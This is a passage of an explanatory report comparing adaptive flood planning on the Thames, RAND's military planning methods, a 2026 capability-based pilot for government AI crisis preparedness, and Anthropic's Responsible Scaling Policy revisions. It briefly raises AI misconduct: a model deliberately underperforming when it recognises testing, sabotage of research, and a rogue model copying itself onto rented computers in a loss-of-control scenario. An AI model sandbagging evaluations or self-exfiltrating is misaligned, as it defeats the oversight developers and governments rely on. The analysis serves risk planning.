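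Two changes supported an earlier upstream deadline. The agency had adopted the highest of the government's 2018 sea-level projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and had raised its estimate of current spring tide levels. Downstream, it had lowered its estimate of current storm tide levels. On its own, that would have allowed a later deadline despite the faster projected sea-level rise, but the agency kept 2040. The deadlines are therefore sensitive to errors in estimates of current tides as well as in projections of future sea levels.

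Reeder and Ranger call their approach "scenario neutral" because planners don't need to know how likely each scenario is. Planners can order the actions without those likelihoods, but the Thames team chose its preferred route by comparing costs under the most likely rate of sea level rise, and the agency now calculates its deadlines from a projection. The method's advantage is that an error in the projection shifts some dates but leaves the rest of the plan usable.

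### The lead-time condition

The agency moved the barrier decision earlier for a different reason. It still expects the existing barrier to be adequate until 2070, but it concluded that planning and approval before construction would take longer than the 2012 plan had allowed.

For the driver with the winter tyres, the interval between trigger and danger only had to cover the wait at the garage. Flood planners also need time to notice that a signpost has reached its trigger and to decide what to do, so their condition is

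*t*(tipping point) − *t*(trigger) ≥ *T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(build).

*Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), from the German development agency GIZ, puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames defences at 20 to 30 years. If this covers everything from the decision to a working barrier, a decision in 2050 would have met the 2070 deadline only if the work took 20 years. A decision in 2040 meets it even if the work takes 30 years, though that would leave no time to spare.

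The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, so up to five years could pass before anyone acted on a change. For a response with a 30-year lead time to be ready by 2070, the sea would have to reach the trigger by 2070 − 30 − 5 = 2035.

To express that trigger as a sea level, planners have to multiply the 35 years by the rate of rise. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, the trigger should sit 35 × 3.6 = 126 millimetres, or about 13 centimetres, below the tipping point. The agency's high projection averages about 10.5 millimetres a year, which requires a margin of 37 centimetres. If planners chose the 13-centimetre margin and the sea then rose at the faster rate, they would have only 12 years' warning instead of the 35 they need.

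The rate of change therefore matters even on a map drawn in centimetres. A wall fails at the same height however fast the water rises, but planners must act earlier when the rise is faster, and a fast enough rise would rule out the actions that take longest to build.

Deciding earlier also means that planners know less when they decide. Reeder and Ranger expected officials to choose the barrier option in 2050, with forty more years of knowledge about the sea. By moving the decision to 2040, the agency cut that to thirty. It has also raised the time it allows for planning the downstream works from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so work on the 2040 walls has to begin by about 2030.

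### Which signals come early enough

The signposts and triggers in DAPP come from the adaptive planning of Walker and others, which Haasnoot and colleagues combined with their own earlier work on pathways. That earlier work gave planners a map but little guidance on turning it into a plan. A trigger can lead planners to defend the existing plan, correct it, take advantage of an opportunity or reassess the whole plan.

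A useful signal must come early enough for the response to be working before the tipping point, and it must be reliable, with few false alarms and few missed warnings. Haasnoot and four colleagues argued in 2015 that the most obvious signposts, those written into the policy's own objectives, are often neither timely nor reliable because they concern rare extremes.

The Thames flood defences are designed for a storm tide with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year. If sea level rise doubled that chance, the probability of at least one such tide in the next 30 years would rise from about 3% to about 6%. Londoners would most likely see none in either case, and seeing one would be only weak evidence that the odds had changed.

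More frequent events can also mislead planners. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014. If the agency had treated 50 closures in any one year as its trigger, it would have started raising the upstream walls decades early. From the barrier's opening in 1982 to mid-2020, only two other years had more than 10 closures, and both were before 2004. Any ten-year average that included 2013–14 was therefore at most 14. The agency has found no statistically significant increase in closures so far. Its limit applies to an average, which guards against such a false alarm but is slower to reflect a real change.

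River flows are just as hard to interpret. Over the past 30 years, 93% of the flows the agency analysed increased, but it cannot yet tell whether this is a lasting change or natural variation. The Dutch have the same difficulty with peak flows on the Rhine.

Average sea level is a much better signpost. It rose by about 15 centimetres at Southend between 1911 and 2018, and the faster rise since 1990 shows up in the gauge records once analysts remove the effects of weather and long tidal cycles. Haasnoot and colleagues also recommend watching population, farmland area and crops, because these change gradually and officials can count them. Each of these measures can change well before a flood or a water shortage.

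Officials may need to set the trigger early even if this makes false alarms more likely. Raising the walls too soon means spending money before they have to and spoiling stretches of riverside, but raising them too late could let water reach the homes of more than a million people. Partly for this reason, the agency plans for the highest of the 2018 scenarios, although it accepts that the sea may rise more slowly.

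A weak scientific signal can still be politically useful. One dry summer provides little evidence about the climate, but Haasnoot and colleagues point out that the public may be more willing to pay for new water works afterwards. The government can use that willingness only if plans are already prepared.

### Lock-in and the cost of changing course

Some early choices make later ones impossible or very expensive, which planners call lock-in. The Dutch could protect the land around the IJsselmeer from flooding by letting the lake rise with the sea, so that excess water still drains out by gravity, or by installing large pumps and keeping the lake at its present level. Choosing the pumps would also rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water, which would decide much of how they prepare for drought.

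Keeping options open on the Thames requires land, which is in very high demand there. A new barrier would probably stand downstream of the existing one, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, and other options need marshes that could store floodwater. The Environment Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. The 2012 plan favoured upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, and the original team had rejected flood storage. The 2023 update found that the costs and benefits of the options had moved much closer together, so the agency reopened all of them. It could not have reopened flood storage if the marshes had been built on in the meantime.

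Whether an option is worth its cost depends on how likely the planners are to use it. Suppose a wall costs £100 million and replacing it later with a higher one costs another £90 million. The same wall with wider foundations costs £120 million, but raising it later costs only £40 million. Ignoring interest, the expected costs are 100 + 90*p* and 120 + 40*p*, where *p* is the chance that the city will need the higher wall. The wider foundations are cheaper on average if *p* is above 40%. As with Bloom's 30% for the Colorado, the planners only have to judge whether *p* is above or below 40%.

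Changing course can also mean removing or altering existing structures. Haasnoot and others have found that including these switching costs makes some pathways considerably more expensive, and that the result depends heavily on when the tipping points arrive and how much weight analysts give to future spending. A pathway that looks cheap because it postpones a large investment may therefore turn out to be expensive.

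Waiting means paying to maintain the old defences in the meantime. The Thames team's appraisal found that this was worth doing to gain time. But the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, around 50% more than in 2012, and attributes the increase partly to inflation and faster deterioration of the defences. This weakens the case for waiting, though the agency still prefers to raise the defences in stages.

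### Why flood planning suits the method

The Thames plan has passed one test. At its first full review, the agency changed several dates without abandoning the plan, and realized early enough that it needed more time to approve a barrier. Harder tests are to come, because the agency has yet to choose a barrier option. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote an earlier finding that researchers had done very little to evaluate how useful adaptation pathways are to practitioners. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that a single plan cannot prove the worth of a planning method unless a competing plan runs in parallel, which is impossible on a single estuary.

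The conditions were also unusually favourable for adaptive planning. Engineers can measure the sea directly, and they have more than a century of readings from Southend. At the recent rate, the sea rises about 11 centimetres in the 30 years it might take to replace the barrier, so the planners have time to respond to what they measure. If the rise accelerates sharply, they will have less time to respond.

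The rate of sea level rise also doesn't depend on how high London builds its walls or when the agency makes its decisions. The plan may affect how many people and buildings are at risk, since people can build more confidently behind good defences, and the population of the protected area grew by 14% between 2009 and 2021. AI developers' policies copy part of this design when they attach safeguards to measured capabilities, but the arrival of those capabilities may depend on what the developers and their rivals decide.

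## Defence planning and its trial on AI crises

Unlike the sea in London's flood planning, a military opponent reacts to an army's plans. It can hide a new weapon, copy an old one or send false signals. Two methods from RAND let American military planners prepare without settling on one forecast. Assumption-Based Planning is James Dewar's procedure for checking the assumptions behind a plan. In capabilities-based planning, planners work out what their forces must be able to do in many different situations. In 2026 a small research team tried capabilities-based planning on AI crises.

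### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends, which lose their predictive power over so long a period. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) set out a five-step alternative.

1. List the assertions about the future on which the plan depends, and keep those whose failure would change it significantly.
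2. Find out which of them could plausibly fail within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption beginning to fail.
4. Take shaping actions, which are meant to prevent the failure (or to hasten it, if the planners would welcome it).
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Picnic hosts cannot stop rain, but they can take hedging actions, such as clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves.

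The RAND team found 23 assumptions underlying a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unwritten. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies did not count as important, because the Army could operate in much the same way alone. To learn what might change, the team asked 16 colleagues to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep and to pose ten yes-or-no questions about the world. This let the team see what their colleagues thought could happen without asking them to predict what would. Because all 16 worked at RAND, they probably thought of a narrower range of surprises than a more varied group would have.

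One of the four vulnerable assumptions the team carried forward was that American long-range weapons would remain effective. Planners could watch for two signposts: rivals demonstrating technology that defeats precision or stealth weapons, and then fielding it. The shaping action was research to keep American weapons ahead of such defences. But a rival might reveal its technology only in battle, as happened with anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, so the team thought the Army should start some hedging at once.

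Dewar and colleagues also offer a test for deciding which actions can wait. If planners expect warning that an assumption is failing, the lead-time condition from the Thames applies. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if the action would still work quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

In the mid-1990s the Army asked RAND to examine Force XXI, its concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed tried to match each assumption in the concept with an Army action. The concept predicted protracted guerrilla or terrorist-like campaigns and said that operations other than war would need many soldiers, but the analysts found no definite action in response to either. The Army already knew about these problems, and the analysts left the remaining steps to its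 planners. The method can help planners find a gap, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fill it. Within a decade, American soldiers were fighting long guerrilla wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

### One assumption in an AI developer's plan

Suppose an AI developer tests each new model for its ability to help novices make biological weapons, and will build stricter filters if a model scores above a set mark. The plan assumes that the developer will see the capability in tests before outsiders use it. This assumption is important because, if it is false, the developer will start building the filters after the misuse they were supposed to prevent.

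It is also vulnerable, even over a single year. Testers may have only a few weeks with the model and fail to bring out its full capabilities. Outsiders may retrain it or connect it to software that the testers did not have. The model might recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it can, or somebody might steal its weights before testing ends.

A confirmed case of misuse would be a clear signpost but would come too late. The developer could instead watch whether outside researchers beat its own team's score on the same test by an agreed margin, or whether a model's score keeps rising for months after release as people find better ways to use it. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be hard to fake because a military opponent may mislead. In AI development, the misleading signal could come from a model that underperforms on purpose, or from managers who don't want a high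 score to delay a release.

As shaping actions, the developer could give testers more time and the same tools as users, let outside experts test the model before release, and repeat the tests when better tools appear. To find hedging actions, its planners would imagine that the assumption has already failed because someone has published a way to get dangerous laboratory instructions from a model that looked safe in every test. The developer would then have to find out who had used the method, restrict access and switch on filters within days. It should therefore keep usage records, release models in stages and have the filters ready beforehand. If it intends to publish the weights, it has to deal with this problem before release, because it can't take them back.

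If the filters take three months to build and the signposts give two weeks' warning, the developer has to start building now, whatever the tests show. The developer then uses the tests to decide when to switch the filters on, rather than when to build them.

A hedge can also weaken a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to backing away from a wild animal to get a head start, which may provoke an attack that standing still would have prevented. Similarly, a developer that trusts its filters may put less effort into testing.

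The method handles combined failures less well. *M* vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^*M* − 1 combinations, so five can fail in 31. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to examine the five single failures and add a combination only when it clearly has distinctive effects. For AI, combined failures may be the most worrying. One unexpectedly large jump in ability could surprise the testers, help users get around the filters and leave the government unprepared, all in the same month.

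### Planning for many situations instead of one war

From Robert McNamara's time as defence secretary in the 1960s, the Pentagon planned its forces around one or two detailed war scenarios. This shortcut worked because the Soviet threat was so large and varied that preparing for it also prepared the US for much else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, officials substituted wars against Iraq and North Korea, and planners came to treat these illustrative scenarios as the requirement their forces had to meet.

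Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) describes the alternative as providing capabilities "suitable for a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances" within a budget that forces choices. Planners still study particular enemies, but they don't fit their forces to a single combination of enemy, warning time and battlefield. They list varied scenarios, identify difficult tasks that matter across them, and ask what each task requires.

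One such task is halting an invasion quickly. The defenders have to move forces into place, establish command, get past air defences and attack the advancing units. They need all four abilities, because excellent transport does not make up for a missing command system. An invading army that meets little resistance can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so stopping it within 100 kilometres requires these abilities almost from the first day.

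In 1979 a Pentagon study of the Persian Gulf led the US to keep equipment for three Marine brigades on ships, for use anywhere in the world. The study's illustrative scenario was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, planners concentrated on defending Iran instead, but the ships were equally useful for defending either country. Iraq did invade Kuwait in 1990, and the Marines used the equipment. Davis presents this as a success for capabilities-based planning, though he was the study's lead author and the war matched its illustrative scenario.

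The Project on Defense Alternatives, a critic of high American military spending, objected that planners who cite "uncertainty" instead of actual threats can justify almost any budget. In the late 1990s the Pentagon was planning to spend only 23% less than the average for 1976–1990, although its main opponent no longer existed. A budget limit forces planners to choose between capabilities, but they still need another way to decide how large the budget should be. Governments that prepare for AI crises will also have to decide how much to spend.

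### Rating what governments could do in an AI crisis

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but planners had not anticipated a disease like COVID-19, which people could pass on without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that governments should identify the actions they would need in many crises instead of preparing for the most likely one. In its pilot, from August 2026, "capability" means something a government can do, such as shutting down access to an AI model, not a model's dangerous ability.

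They chose four classes of crisis and described each with three yes-or-no distinctions, or axes, which gives 2³ = 8 possible combinations per class.

| Class of crisis | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over an AI system | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself recursively? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that actor authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
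| Biological | Is the outcome intended? Is the use authorised? Is access concentrated? |
| Cyber | Is the outcome intended? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

They looked for a scenario for every combination and chose the most severe when several fitted. A full grid would have 32 scenarios, but the rating matrix has 28 and one chart shows 29.

Each government capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The team listed 65 and had time to rate 13, each at most twice. For every scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

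- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?

They then scored effectiveness from 1 (makes no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis), and side effects from 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (for example, harm that lasts for years after the government stops). Finally, they applied five decision rules that a government might adopt.

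| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, has an effectiveness of at least 2, and does not have severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It has an effectiveness of 3 and does not have severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It has an effectiveness of at least 2 and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and has an effectiveness of at least 2 |
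| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing conditions, and the scenario is an existential threat |

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers, and the raters judge that cutting off the computing power would be necessary, with an effectiveness of 3 and side effects of 2. The capability to cut off computing power would count under the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules. It would not count under the do-no-harm rule because of its side effects, and would count under the worst-case rule only if the raters classed the scenario as existential. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts, much like the satisficing measure that RDM analysts use.

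### Which capabilities came out ahead

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under almost every rule. They helped in many crises but were rarely decisive. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions scored 0.04, or about one of 28 scenarios, while containing a deployed model scored 0.32, or about nine.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up in a fuller study, a government could act before deciding how much risk it accepts. But the rules agree partly because of how they are defined. Anything that counts under the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule also counts under the no-regret rule, and the worst-case rule is the load-bearing rule applied to fewer scenarios. All five also use the same ratings, so a rating error would carry over from one rule to the next.

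For 12 of the 13 capabilities, the team judged that governments would mostly be unable to improvise in time. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyber crises, where existing institutions could do more. By the test Dewar's team used for the Army, a government should consider preparing these capabilities now unless it can count on enough warning. But none of the six axes describes how fast a crisis develops or how much warning the government gets, so the scenarios don't vary either systematically.

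In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were both useful and irreplaceable, far more than in biological scenarios. If a response needs all 12, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the response has only a 28% chance of succeeding (0.9¹²). Perfecting the two leading coordination capabilities would raise that to 35%. A ranking of individual capabilities is therefore a poor guide to preparing for loss of control, since a government could fund the top of the list and still be unable to respond.

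The figure of 12 is uncertain. The raters asked whether a response would work without one capability, assuming that the others it relied on were missing and that those it handed over to were in place. Few governments have faced such a crisis, so "necessary" is an informed guess, and a strict rater would list more capabilities as irreplaceable than a lenient one. The team also hasn't rated the other 52 capabilities, some of which may be irreplaceable. In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 rated capabilities was irreplaceable. The team thought that either its list lacked the right capability or the problem was not one for emergency response.

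The team's practical advice, which depends less on these numbers, is to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and to check which contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators would work in an emergency. Both steps are inexpensive and unlikely to be regretted. Mengesha and colleagues cite research finding that during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, governments built these networks only after the crisis had begun.

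### Leaving out the weights

Mengesha and colleagues assigned no probabilities to their scenarios, because estimating them would have brought back the prediction problem they were trying to avoid. They acknowledge that this is "a stance and not neutrality". As with the Colorado River futures, counting the scenarios weights each one equally, so whoever chooses the scenarios also chooses the weights. An older American list of 15 national planning scenarios included 12 related to terrorism. A simple count on that list could have given a score of 80% to a capability that worked only against terrorism, and at most 20% to one that worked only in the other three scenarios.

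In the AI pilot, seven scenarios are existential, so together they have a quarter of the weight. That is too much for someone who thinks such crises are very unlikely, and too little for someone who thinks their severity outweighs everything else. The library was skewed further towards extreme cases because more severe scenarios were preferred whenever several fitted the same combination.

A government could look for the scenario weights at which its decision would change, as Bloom did for the Colorado River. Suppose that coordination is rated effective in 16 of the 21 less severe scenarios and 3 of the 7 existential ones, and containment in 4 of the less severe scenarios and all 7 existential ones. If every scenario has equal weight, coordination leads by 68% to 39%. Containment overtakes it only if the existential scenarios together have more than half the weight. More raters need to fill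 in the real matrix before anyone repeats this calculation with it, because neither the weights nor the decision rules can correct bad ratings.

The pilot also has no triggers. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately limited it to what a government should be able to do and did not cover when it should pay for each capability, though they want governments to review the scenarios and ratings at agreed signposts. AI developers publish something like triggers in their if-then commitments, in which they promise to apply stated safeguards, or to halt, if an AI system shows a stated capability. But these promises bind only the developers. A government still needs people who can check whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the legal power to act if the developer does not.

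## Anthropic's scaling policy as an adaptive pathway

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, became the first large AI developer to publish if-then commitments. It called them its Responsible Scaling Policy and had revised them eight times by July 2026. In that time its models came close to several of the capabilities named in the policy, so the revisions show how a company treats such promises when they start to require sacrifices.

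*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the best-known argument for promises of this kind, appeared a year after the policy's first version and explained the idea to readers outside the field. Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Karnofsky's example

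Karnofsky calls a capability threshold a "tripwire". In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if it can guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education but no specialist knowledge, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The chance of success only has to be above 10%.

Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects that in practice such a developer would have to pause development earlier, when the first warning signs appeared.

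The ideal test would ask a group of novices to make the weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had no model. Since nobody can run that test, developers could set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, much as Active Site did. They could also have a human expert act as a future model over a chat channel, then use the points where people get stuck to write quick questions for real models. Most developers in 2024 used simple question sets, which are far easier than building a weapon. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes might be close to it or still far off. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to act when the tests suggest the tripwire is near.

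Karnofsky ties the safeguards to a capability because people who disagree about dates can still accept the same rule. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it is decades away expects to do little more than run the tests for now. The Dutch planners gained the same advantage by drawing their map in centimetres of sea level. He also points out that many different dangers call for the same protections, such as strong security for the weights, so some of the work would be useful even if developers had worried about the wrong danger.

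Companies still need dates to plan hiring, and Karnofsky expected developers to forecast when their models would reach the tripwire so that the safeguards would be ready by then. He acknowledged that if-then commitments don't suit harms that build up from many small incidents, and he did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped that regulators could adopt proven practices in "two or so years". Until then, a company might include an escape clause releasing it from its promise if a developer without such a promise was close to building a more capable model.

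### Levels, margins and the first activation

Anthropic modelled its original AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level combined a set of capabilities with the protections they required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

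The first version also contained something close to the Thames planners' lead-time margin. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. It planned to design the tests to give warning a sixfold increase before a model became dangerous. If a model narrowly passed one test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold and the model would still be below the dangerous level at the next test.

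The sixfold margin lasts less time when progress is faster. In a footnote to a later version, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with ninefold growth a year and double that pace with 81-fold growth. The margin would last about ten months at the first rate (ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years) and about five months at the second.

Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). In it, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict growth in ability that precisely. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

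In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates and extended the time limit between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic would now argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. It had sensible reasons, since the three-month limit had led to rushed tests and a fixed test can miss a new danger. But the policy no longer stated how early the warning had to come.

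In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give novices serious help with weapons, but it had not established this either. Trials to settle the question could have taken months, with the model either on sale or held back in the meantime. Anthropic was able to take the cautious course and act before the question was settled because it had prepared. In October 2024 it had described the protections it was building, including access controls, filters on requests and answers, and a procedure for responding to new ways around them. Of all the triggers in the policy's history, this one worked best, because the sign came early enough and the promised action followed.

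Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month, so that it no longer covered theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may be right, but the company relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

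### Giving up the unilateral pause

The next threshold Anthropic approached concerned AI research. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of its junior researchers, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic had treated the weapons threshold as crossed the year before. It did not do so with this one, but it published a report on whether the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one the threshold would have required.

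Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is from July. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, alongside what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally".

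Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control.

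Karnofsky foresaw the problem with rivals when he suggested escape clauses in 2024. Under his version, a company's promise to pause stands until a reckless rival gets close. Anthropic went further, promising to delay in only two situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong safety argument, but only while its lead is significant. If the protections take nine months to build and the lead is four months, the commitment to delay would end around the fourth month.

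In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to try to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Since April it has also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause, but it already had that freedom before it had a policy.

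In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The same objection applies to the second clause. Even if all the rivals were careful, Anthropic would have trouble proving it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that developers' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can claim to match its competitors while releasing models on whatever terms it likes. It also agrees with Anthropic that one company's protections achieve less if others have none.

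Some critics think that people who worked on conditional promises should instead have pressed governments for measures that slow AI directly, such as legal liability for harm or limits on data centres. Defenders answer that politicians have shown little interest in slowing AI by any route, and that the company policies did at least shape legislation. GovAI says the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act built on them. Both sides may be right about the politics, but Karnofsky's case depended on regulators eventually enforcing what companies had tried out, and Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise before any law obliged its rivals to pause.

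### The policy beside the Thames plan

Version 3.4 contains most of the parts that DAPP planners would look for.

| Part of a DAPP plan | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Compared with the Thames plan |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The benefits of its models should exceed their costs to the world | The Thames has a measurable standard, a storm tide with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance |
| Signpost | Tests of each model, trends in test scores, and a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic takes the readings itself, and only some of its reports must have an outside review |
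| Trigger | Four capability thresholds: known weapons, novel weapons, AI systems able to commit serious sabotage, and automated research | Three of the four have no margin for lead time |
| Action | Filters, security, monitoring and alignment tests | The plan for each threshold doesn't include a halt |
| Tipping point | Protections against ordinary misuse stop being adequate when a model can replace rare weapons experts | Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the industry at that point, but does not promise it for itself |
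| Alternative path | Delay, if Anthropic leads clearly or if all its rivals are careful | No path for a close race with a careless rival |
| Who may change the plan | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A change can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it |

The policy's objective is its weakest part. The earlier policy aimed to keep Anthropic's own risk below an acceptable level, whatever others did. Under the new one, Anthropic may accept a high risk if its benefits justify it or if rivals would impose a similar risk anyway. When the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve. That is a real check on management, but an objective this vague sets no clear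 tipping point, which is also a problem with some Dutch water targets.

Anthropic also changes its plan far more often than the Environment Agency, which took eleven years to publish its first update. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, partly because it was learning quickly about a new subject. But a developer may also spare itself expensive work by redefining a threshold, whereas a flood agency gains nothing by understating the sea level.

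Anthropic added the threshold for automated research in October 2024 and has changed its definition four times since. It now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is causing a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. The doubling must plausibly be due largely to automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

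In July, Anthropic decided how its threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI kept it steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it would have no reason to expect progress to accelerate. This fits the threshold's purpose, but if the shortage then ended, the pace could double within months, and the signpost would have given little warning.

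### Meeting a threshold on expectation

METR, whose estimate of doubled progress helped to move the AI Futures Project's dates, also compared Anthropic's figures with Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the unpublished version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not. By November, others were less hesitant. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report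 and the policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock market listing documents that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Anthropic judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold on its own.

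Acting on expectations makes sense here because test scores measure what past research achieved, so by the time they show faster progress, researchers have already been working faster for some time. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before. Acting on expectations restores some of the lead time the company lost when it dropped the sixfold margin. But outsiders can't check these expectations. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions to METR's report included its forecasts.

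Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to doing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development, using AI systems to search those logs for threats, and testing Claude's behaviour, partly by examining its internal workings. Anthropic must also be better at finding weaknesses in its own filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them. If a Risk Report covers a model that meets this threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer the full text.

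According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished one of these measures, a system for finding weaknesses in the filters, on 6 October. That was about five weeks before it declared the threshold met and almost three months before its own deadline. But if the July models had already crossed the threshold, the system was nearly three months late, so measuring the lead time requires agreement on when the danger began.

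### Thresholds at other developers

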